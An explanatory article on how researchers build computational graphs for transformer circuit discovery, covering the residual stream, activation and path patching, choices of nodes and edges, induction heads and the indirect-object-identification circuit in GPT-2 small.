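# Building the computational graph for transformer circuit discovery

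## What a transformer circuit is and what has to be chosen before the search

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a trained neural network that produces one particular behaviour. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a researcher may want to know which parts of the model produce that answer. To find out, the researcher describes the model as a graph of parts and links, then removes links until little is left beyond what the behaviour needs. The remaining graph is the circuit. The same model can be described by many different graphs, and the choice of graph limits which circuits the search can find.

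### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, predict each token from the tokens before it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the steps in pseudocode. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding, and usually adds a position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Without position information, the model would treat the text as an unordered bag of words.

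This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers communicate. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are the two types of component that read from the stream and add to it. Each layer of the model has several heads in parallel, followed by one MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

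An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position $i$ it multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score. A softmax turns the scores for all positions up to $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head takes from each position $j$, and the value $v_j$ is the information it takes. The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix.

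An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The hidden units between the two matrices are its neurons. Layer norm rescales the stream vector before each component reads it, and once more before the output. The unembedding matrix turns the final stream vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

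### Nodes, edges and circuits

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes connected by arrows, called edges, in which no path along the arrows returns to its start. A transformer's computation fits this form because no later layer feeds an earlier one. In circuit discovery, a node is a unit such as the embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or the logits. An edge carries the output of one node (the source) to an input of another (the destination is that input).

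*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for drawing edges. Wherever the model computes $f(a+b)$, the graph gets an edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. Since the residual stream is a sum of outputs, this rule produces a factorized graph, in which each component is linked directly to every earlier component whose output it can read, however many layers lie between them. In GPT-2 small, each attention head receives edges from everything in earlier layers, each MLP layer receives edges from everything in earlier layers and from the heads in its own layer, and the logits receive edges from everything.

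Other graphs give exactly the same outputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a residual graph, which keeps the residual stream as a chain of running totals, and a "treeified" graph, which separates every path from input to output. The treeified graph lets a researcher test whole chains of components, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them is often impractical.

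Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), using the "Mary and John" sentences. To test whether a subgraph is responsible, researchers replace what lies outside it with uninformative values and check whether the behaviour survives. In practice, then, a circuit is a subgraph that keeps the behaviour when every edge outside it carries a replacement. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accept in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such a definition depends on the method, because the circuit varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

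Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues measured it by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The full model averaged 3.56 over their sentences. Their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of that, a difference of 0.46. Other studies compare the whole output distribution, usually by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Small differences in the test can greatly change the result. In the experiments of Makou and colleagues, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing edges of every selected source than when they kept only the selected edges.

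### Patching

Removing a part of a transformer during a run means replacing its output with another value, because later parts still need an input from it. Patching replaces an activation (a value inside the network) in a run on one prompt with its value from a run on another.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". This is the clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour. The corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", is a near copy that does not. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the clean prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and concern a location, so patching a component that handles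 only those facts has no effect.

The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect. For IOI, a corrupted prompt that uses different names but keeps their pattern shows where the model represents the names themselves. To find the components that respond to one name occurring twice, the researcher has to use a corrupted prompt without the repetition.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the two directions can give different results. For example, if component C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it.

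A patch may apply to a node or to an edge. If the researcher patches a node's output, every later component that reads it receives the change. An edge patch is narrower, as Miller and colleagues explain, because only one destination receives it. Write $u_d$ for the input of destination $d$, which is a sum of outputs that includes the output of source $s$. The patched input is

$$u_d' = u_d - s_{\text{clean}} + s_{\text{corrupted}}$$

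and every other reader of $s$ still gets the clean value.

The replacement can be zero or a mean activation instead of a value from another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues object that it is arbitrary, because later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Zeros also gave noisy results in their experiments, so they used a mean. A mean over a set of reference prompts removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Every original IOI sentence repeats a name, and a mean over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

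A value from a single other prompt has the advantage of being one the model actually produces, whereas an average may resemble no activation that ever occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that, because the network is non-linear, patching in the average activation can give a different result from patching in many sampled activations and averaging their effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant fitted by optimization.

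No replacement value works best in every case. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, generally prefer values from corrupted prompts. But on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, their search did poorly with those values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Zeros also test the finished subgraph differently, because a corrupted prompt still supplies much ordinary information, such as grammar, through the edges outside the circuit. Chen and colleagues call a subgraph a "sheaf" if it can do the task even when those edges carry nothing. For IOI they found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both solved the task perfectly but shared only 96 edges. A faithful subgraph is therefore one circuit for the behaviour, and the same graph may contain others.

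### Three steps, of which the search is the last

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that earlier researchers had followed by hand. The first step is to choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a metric. One of their examples is a study of GPT-2 small by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, which used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model should continue with a number above 17, and the metric is the probability it gives to such numbers minus the probability it gives to other numbers.

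In the second step, the researcher chooses the graph's level of detail, such as heads and MLP layers or single neurons, and which nodes to connect. In the third step, the researcher patches edges and removes those that make little difference to the metric. Conmy and colleagues automated only this third step, with the ACDC algorithm, which tests the edges one after another.

The search starts from a graph $G$ and returns a subgraph $H \subseteq G$. It can delete edges of $G$, but it cannot add edges or divide an edge or a node into finer parts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) represents the result of a search as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each edge of the given graph. A link missing from $G$ therefore cannot appear in any circuit the search returns, even if the model relies on it heavily.

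A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still omit components the task needs, because whatever the researcher leaves out of the graph keeps running. Wang and colleagues searched only over attention heads, so their IOI circuit contains only heads. The model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, but a search over heads could not show what those layers contributed.

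### What the researcher has to settle

The edges must match what the model computes, but as Conmy and colleagues note, more than one graph can meet this requirement. Much of the variation between published graphs is in their nodes, attention head inputs and treatment of layer norm.

**Nodes.** A node can be a whole layer, a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, and it can stand for one token position or for all of them. Finer nodes make the search much larger because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes (*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, 2025). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared five models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Its conclusions also depended on the choice of node. Circuits of heads and MLP layers recurred from prompt to prompt but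 looked much alike across tasks, while circuits of neurons were specific to their task and hardly recurred between prompts.

An earlier component can affect an attention head through the head's query, key or value. The graph can either merge these into one input, so that each edge feeds all three, or split them, so that each receives separate edges.

The scale that layer norm applies depends on everything a component reads, so patching one edge into the component can change the effect of all its other incoming edges. Elhage and colleagues set layer norm aside for simplicity. According to Tan and colleagues, circuit-discovery methods treat it as part of the destination component, which keeps the graph an exact description of the model. The researcher must still choose whether to recompute the scale from the patched input or freeze it at its value from the unpatched run.

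### One small model, several graphs

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, observe that expanding or combining nodes gives different graphs of the same computation. A transformer with one layer, two attention heads, no MLP layer and no layer norm is enough to see this. If $x$ is the embedding and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the heads, then

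$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\big(x + h_1(x) + h_2(x)\big)$$

Programmers usually write the attention layer as a single operation that stacks the two heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the two products. The graph can therefore represent the layer as one node or two without changing the logits.

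| Graph | Edges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer as one node | embedding → layer; embedding → logits; layer → logits | 3 |
| Two heads, merged inputs | embedding → each head; embedding → logits; each head → logits | 5 |
| Two heads, split inputs | embedding → query, key and value of each head; embedding → logits; each head → logits | 9 |

Suppose that on the clean prompt the direct edge from the embedding contributes 2 to the logit difference, head 1 contributes 3 and head 2 contributes −3, and that on the corrupted prompt both heads contribute nothing. In the three-edge graph, patching the edge from the attention layer to the logits leaves the difference at 2, so the search discards that edge and attention seems to play no part. In the five-edge graph, patching head 1's edge to the logits changes the difference to −1, and patching head 2's changes it to 5. A search that tests edges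 one at a time and penalizes any departure from the full model's output keeps both. Exact cancellation is contrived, but heads with opposing effects do occur. Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small raise the logit of the correct name and others lower it.

Splitting each head's input into query, key and value also lets the circuit show which of the three matters. Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their last token, and head 1, at that position, attends almost entirely to earlier tokens on either prompt. The keys and values at the earlier positions are then identical in both runs, and only the query makes a difference. In the nine-edge graph, the search can keep the edge into head 1's query and drop the edges into its key and value. In the five-edge graph, it keeps the single edge from the embedding to head 1, so the circuit doesn't show which input mattered.

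## 2021: the residual stream written as a sum of component outputs

The factorized graph is based on equations that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2021. They studied small transformers, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, by reading the weights rather than searching for circuits by patching. Programmers usually write a transformer in the form that runs fastest, which makes it hard to see which part affects which. Elhage and colleagues instead wrote the computation as a sum with one term for each component, which gives exactly the same outputs.

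Some of the mathematics was older. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had expanded image-recognition networks with the same additive structure into a collection of paths. Elhage and colleagues also credit Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, with deriving the same path structure for attention layers. Elhage and colleagues contributed the use of this structure to explain how a trained model produces a particular behavior.

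### The additive expansion

Take a transformer with attention layers only, and leave aside biases and layer norm (which disturbs the sum). Let $x^0$ be the embedding, $x^l$ the residual stream after layer $l$, and $H_l$ the set of heads in layer $l$. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it:

$$x^l = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h \in H_l} h(x^{l-1})$$

Substituting the equation for $x^1$ into the one for $x^2$ gives

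$$x^2 = x^0 + \sum_{h \in H_1} h(x^0) + \sum_{h \in H_2} h(x^1)$$

and repeating the substitution gives, for any layer,

$$x^l = x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \sum_{h \in H_k} h(x^{k-1})$$

A head in layer $l+1$ reads $x^l$, so its input is the embedding plus the output of every head in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues add a term to this sum for each MLP layer.

This is why the graph links components in non-adjacent layers. The output of a head in layer 1 reaches a head in layer 10 as a separate term. The layers between add terms of their own but do not transform that one. The later head then multiplies its whole input by a matrix such as $W_Q$, and multiplication distributes over a sum:

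$$W_Q x^l = W_Q x^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \sum_{h \in H_k} W_Q\, h(x^{k-1})$$

Each head's last step is to multiply by its output matrix $W_O^h$, so the fixed matrix $W_Q W_O^h$ connects an earlier head $h$ to a later head's query. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

An edge in this graph means only that one component can affect another. A head reads from and writes to subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands, so two heads can use different subspaces and hardly interact. A later component can also cancel an earlier output by adding its negative to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The earlier component still has an edge to each component after the cancellation, which receives the original output along that edge and the negative along another.

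The residual stream is hard to study directly because so many neurons write to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred to separate the individual links between components. Single dimensions of the stream would also make poor nodes, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

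### One attention layer as several heads

An attention layer can be one node or several because its output matrix divides into blocks. Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the results of two heads, each a weighted sum of value vectors. Cutting the matrix into one block of columns per head gives

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

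Most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads, each producing a result of 64 numbers. The stacked vector has 768 entries, and the 768-by-768 output matrix divides into 12 blocks of 64 columns. Programmers stack the results because one large multiplication runs faster than 12 small ones. The sum on the right lets each head be a node in the graph with its own output. All heads in a layer read the same $x^{l-1}$, so no edge runs between them.

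An MLP layer's output can also be written as a sum over its neurons, where each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector of output weights (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Researchers can therefore use individual neurons as nodes without changing the model.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head's four matrices always act in pairs. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

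$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK (query-key) matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) matrix determines what it adds to the stream when it attends to a given position. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, since any query, key, value and output matrices with the same QK and OV products would give the same head.

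The separation causes errors in models with one attention layer. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV matrix raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" when "keep" is attended to. The OV matrix's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

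Once the attention pattern is known, the rest of the head is linear. Recording all the patterns in a first run and holding them fixed in a second makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. Some later graphs depend on this step.

### Three kinds of composition

With two attention layers, a head can use the output of an earlier head. Let $f$ be a head in layer 1, $g$ a head in layer 2, and $f_i$ the vector that $f$ adds at position $i$. If layer 1 has no other heads, $g$ reads $x^0_i + f_i$ at each position, and its score becomes

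$$s_{ij} = (x^0_i + f_i)^\top W_{QK}^g (x^0_j + f_j)$$

Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{0\top} W_{QK}^g x_j^0 \;+\; f_i^\top W_{QK}^g x_j^0 \;+\; x_i^{0\top} W_{QK}^g f_j \;+\; f_i^\top W_{QK}^g f_j$$

The term $f_i^\top W_{QK}^g x_j^0$ is Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output forms part of the later head's query. The term $x_i^{0\top} W_{QK}^g f_j$ is K-composition, in which it forms part of the key. The last term combines both. V-composition is the case in which the earlier head's output forms part of the value. It adds the following to the output of $g$:

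$$\sum_j A^g_{ij}\, W_{OV}^g f_j = \sum_k (A^g A^f)_{ik}\, W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^f\, x_k^0$$

This has the form of an ordinary head with attention pattern $A^g A^f$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^f$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, because they change $g$'s attention pattern. A graph with split inputs has a separate edge from $f$ to $g$ for each kind of composition, while a graph with merged inputs has one edge for all three.

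Elhage and colleagues estimated the strength of each kind from the weights alone. For K-composition they used

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^f \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^g \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^f \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they examined, the only sizeable value seemed to be K-composition with a single layer-1 head. A bug in their software had distorted this result. The corrected figure keeps that link but adds others, mainly from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The measure itself has drawn competitors: the one that Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose reproduces the known links between heads in the IOI task more clearly.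 No measure of this type uses a prompt, however, so a high value cannot show that the model relies on the link for a given behaviour.

To measure V-composition alone, Elhage and colleagues also recorded every attention pattern and forced the model to use those patterns in all later runs. In the first of these runs, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the stream instead, leaving only the direct path from embedding to logits. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which restored paths through one head but not through two. The difference in the model's error between successive runs measures what each longer set of paths contributes. Paths through two heads contributed little, though Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

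### The induction head

The 2021 work is best known for the induction head, a mechanism that K-composition makes possible. An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If the text is "red fox saw red" and each word is one token, the model should predict "fox", and it does so in two steps.

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At position 2 it adds information about "red" to the stream, where the embedding of "fox" already is.
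2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the embedding of "red". Its key at position 2 includes what the previous-token head wrote there. Query and key match, so the head attends to position 2. Its value there comes from the embedding of "fox", and its OV matrix raises the logit of "fox".

If $f$ is the previous-token head, then $f_j = W_{OV}^f x_{j-1}^0$, and the K-composition term of the score is

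$$x_i^{0\top}\, W_{QK}^g\, W_{OV}^f\, x_{j-1}^0$$

The two matrices between the embeddings must give a high number when token $i$ and token $j-1$ are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked the matching and the copying by computing eigenvalues. If a matrix from tokens to tokens has mostly positive eigenvalues, tokens tend to raise their own scores. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both operations. Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a matrix copies. They also gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics could not help, and the heads still attended to the correct positions.

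The induction head's attention pattern shows that it attends to "fox" but not how it found that position, which it could not have done without layer 1. In a graph with split inputs, the circuit has edges from the embedding to the induction head's query and value, and an edge from the previous-token head to its key. With merged inputs, the circuit has only two edges into the induction head, one from the embedding and one from the previous-token head. It would have the same two edges if the previous-token head supplied the query or the value instead of the key.

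### Three drawings of one model

The residual, factorized and "treeified" graphs that Miller and colleagues distinguish correspond to three ways of writing the same equations. All three can describe a toy model with two layers, one head in each ($f$, then $g$), no MLP layers and merged inputs.

The residual chain keeps the running totals, $x^1 = x^0 + f(x^0)$ and $x^2 = x^1 + g(x^1)$, with each addition as a node:

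```
embedding ──┬────────────► + ──┬────────────► + ──► logits
            └──► head f ───┘   └──► head g ───┘
```

The factorized graph removes the additions and connects each source to everything that can read it:

```
embedding ──► head f, head g, logits
head f    ──► head g, logits
head g    ──► logits
```

The tree writes out every input in full, as in $W_U\big(x^0 + f(x^0) + g(x^0 + f(x^0))\big)$. It needs a new copy of a component each time the component appears:

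```
logits
├── embedding
├── head f
│   └── embedding
└── head g
    ├── embedding
    └── head f
        └── embedding
```

Splitting each head's input into query, key and value increases the number of edges in all three. The counts below treat a head with three inputs as one node.

| Drawing | Nodes, merged | Edges, merged | Nodes, split | Edges, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual chain | 6 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
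| Factorized graph | 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Tree | 8 | 7 | 22 | 21 |

The drawings differ in what a researcher can patch separately. The residual chain allows node patches, and the factorized graph also allows edge patches. But patching the factorized graph's edge from the embedding to $f$ changes the output of $f$ for both $g$ and the logits. In the tree, the researcher can patch the embedding under one copy of $f$ and leave the other copy unchanged, as is done in path patching, a method from 2022 and 2023.

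The two branches under $g$ do not contribute separate amounts to the logits, because attention is non-linear and $g(x^0 + f(x^0))$ is generally not $g(x^0) + g(f(x^0))$. Ferrando and colleagues get a full separation by reducing each head to its OV matrix. The toy model then multiplies out into one term for each path:

$$\text{logits} = W_U x^0 + W_U W_{OV}^f x^0 + W_U W_{OV}^g x^0 + W_U W_{OV}^g W_{OV}^f x^0$$

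### Why paths outnumber edges

Suppose the toy model grows to $L$ layers, still with one head each and merged inputs. The head in layer $l$ receives an edge from the embedding and from each of the $l-1$ earlier heads, and sends one to the logits, which makes $l+1$ new edges. Together with the direct edge from embedding to logits, the factorized graph has

$$1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (l+1) = \frac{(L+1)(L+2)}{2}$$

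edges, a number that grows with the square of the depth. Paths multiply instead. Every path through the earlier layers can either pass through the new head or go around it, so each layer doubles their number to reach $2^L$. With 12 layers there are 91 edges and 4,096 paths.

The gap between the number of edges and the number of paths widens with more heads per layer. With $H$ heads in each layer, Dong and colleagues count $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads, which sums to $(1+H)^L$ over all lengths. An attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer would have 9,793 edges with merged inputs and about 23 trillion paths. If the inputs are split, a path can enter each head in three ways, and the number of paths rises to $(1+3H)^L$.

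Most long paths may matter little. Veit and colleagues found that in a 110-layer image network, most of the training signal came through paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Deleting one layer, which removes half the paths, usually did not noticeably change performance. Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain bounds on the weights, stacked attention without skip connections or MLP layers rapidly makes all positions alike, and concluded that attention networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. But the paths Dong and colleagues studied follow only the values from layer to layer and treat the attention patterns as given. The link that makes an induction head work lies inside an attention pattern, so their analysis omits it.

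### Bias terms and other constants

Most components of GPT-2 also add learned constants called biases. Elhage and colleagues omitted them because one can fold them into the weights by giving the stream an extra dimension that always equals one. A graph of a real model still has to include the biases somewhere.

A bias $b_V$ on a head's values has a simple effect, because the attention weights add up to one:

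$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O (W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j + W_O b_V$$

The head adds $W_O b_V$ wherever it attends. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for studying the insides of language models, therefore moves the value biases of all heads in a layer into that layer's output bias:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h b_V^h$$

The layer's output is unchanged, and it no longer matters which head a constant came from. Query biases can't be moved this way because their effect on attention scores varies by position. They stay inside the head, just as neuron biases stay inside their MLP layer.

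The graph can leave an output bias in its component's output, or treat it as a fixed part of the stream that no search removes. Whether this choice matters depends on the replacement value. Let a source's output be $c + r$, where $c$ is the same on every prompt and $r$ varies. If the researcher patches the edge to a destination with input $u$, using a value from a corrupted prompt, the constant cancels:

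$$u' = u - (c + r_{\text{clean}}) + (c + r_{\text{corrupted}}) = u - r_{\text{clean}} + r_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Replacing the output with zero gives $u' = u - c - r_{\text{clean}}$, which also removes the constant bias $c$. If $c = 5$, $r_{\text{clean}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{corrupted}} = -1$, then substituting the corrupted output lowers the destination's input by 2, and substituting zero lowers it by 6. If the bias were moved out of the source, substituting zero would lower the input by only 1.

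Other constants behave like biases. The search of Conmy and colleagues had worked only with zeros on two tiny built-to-order transformers, one of which Miller and colleagues examined. This transformer outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The edge from the input to its second-layer head supplies only the position of each token, which is identical on every prompt of the same length, so a search that uses corrupted prompts can drop the edge, while one that uses zeros must keep it. The reference circuit assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under corrupted prompts as the reference, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

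### What the 2021 work left out

The largest omission, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness, is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their method multiplies weight matrices along a path, and this doesn't work through an MLP layer because the layer applies a non-linear function. They could still write each neuron's input as a sum over the embedding and earlier heads, and the last MLP layer's effect on the logits as a matrix product. But they had little success working out what individual neurons represent.

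Unlike their analysis, the graph requires only that each component add its output to the stream. MLP layers do this, so an MLP layer can be a node even if nobody can interpret its weights. Li and Subramani found circuits of heads and MLP layers for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta. MLP layers were about 4% of the available nodes but up to 41% of a circuit. With one of their two scoring methods, the circuits of two Gemma 2 models from Google consisted almost entirely of MLP layers.

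## 2022 to early 2023: separate query, key and value inputs in circuits found by hand

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues extended this approach from two-layer models to GPT-2 small. They traced the IOI behaviour backwards from the logits, mostly by patching. For each attention head they reached, they asked whether earlier heads affected its query, key or value.

### The task

An IOI sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again as the subject of the main clause. The correct next word is the other name. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average probability it assigned to the correct name was 49%.

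In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", five tokens matter: "Mary", the first "John", the "went" that follows it, the second "John", and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, so their circuit also shows where in the sentence each head acts. Their corrupted prompts keep the template but use three unrelated names.

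### Path patching

To learn whether one head affects another head's query, a researcher has to patch only that connection. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. For example, the source could be head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, both counted from zero) and the destination could be the query of head 9.9. The method needs four runs.

| Run | Prompt | Head 8.6 | Other heads | MLP layers and layer norm | What the researcher saves |
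|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupted | Runs normally | Run normally | Run normally | Output of 8.6 |
| 2 | Clean | Runs normally | Run normally | Run normally | Outputs of all heads |
| 3 | Clean | Gives its output from run 1 | Give their outputs from run 2 | Recomputed | New query of 9.9 |
| 4 | Clean | Runs normally | Run normally, but 9.9 uses the query from run 3 | Recomputed | Logit difference |

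In run 3, the effect of 8.6 on 9.9 is direct because every other head still gives its clean output, so the change at 8.6 cannot reach 9.9 through a third head. In run 4, later heads can respond to the new behaviour of 9.9, so the logit difference measures how much the link matters to the final answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

A direct path here may still pass through MLP layers, because run 3 recomputes them. If head 8.6 changes the output of the MLP in layer 8, and that output changes the query of head 9.9, the method counts the whole effect as direct. In a graph with MLP layers as nodes, the same effect would be indirect and take two edges, so whether an effect is direct depends on which components are nodes.

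Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized the method in 2023 to any set of paths from input to output. Consider a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$:

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of the output of $f_0$, the researcher puts the corrupted input into that path alone:

$$y' = f_1\big(f_0(x_{\text{corrupted}}) + x_{\text{clean}}\big) + f_0(x_{\text{clean}}) + x_{\text{clean}}$$

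If $y'$ stays close to $y$, the hypothesis passes the test. Wang and colleagues had patched one link at a time and looked for a large drop, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch every path that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, all at once, and look for no change. Their test can show that the remaining paths are sufficient, but it cannot show that the model uses no others. For example, if the majority of several heads determines the answer, a hypothesis that includes only a bare majority of them will pass.

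### The circuit, from the logits backwards

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference. They called these name mover heads because the heads attend from "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend in the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the correct name.

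Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Of the three inputs, they patched only the queries. They left out the values because the name movers' OV matrices simply copy names, with the input name having one of the five highest output logits in over 95% of samples. They left out the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Patching the queries revealed four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called S-inhibition heads because these heads reduce attention to the subject, "John".

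The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". For these heads, Wang and colleagues tested all three inputs. The values mattered most, and they found four heads that act through them. Two are duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went". Three more heads of these types act through the keys, and no head had a significant direct effect through the queries. By patching the induction heads' keys at "went", Wang and colleagues also found two previous-token heads.

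| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mostly to | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | S-inhibition values (0.1, 3.0) and keys (0.10) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | S-inhibition values (5.5, 6.9) and keys (5.8, 5.9) |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers |
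| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | logits, in the opposite direction |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers only when they knocked out all three name movers. The logit difference fell by just 5% because the backup heads had taken over. Path patching in the intact model had given little sign of them.

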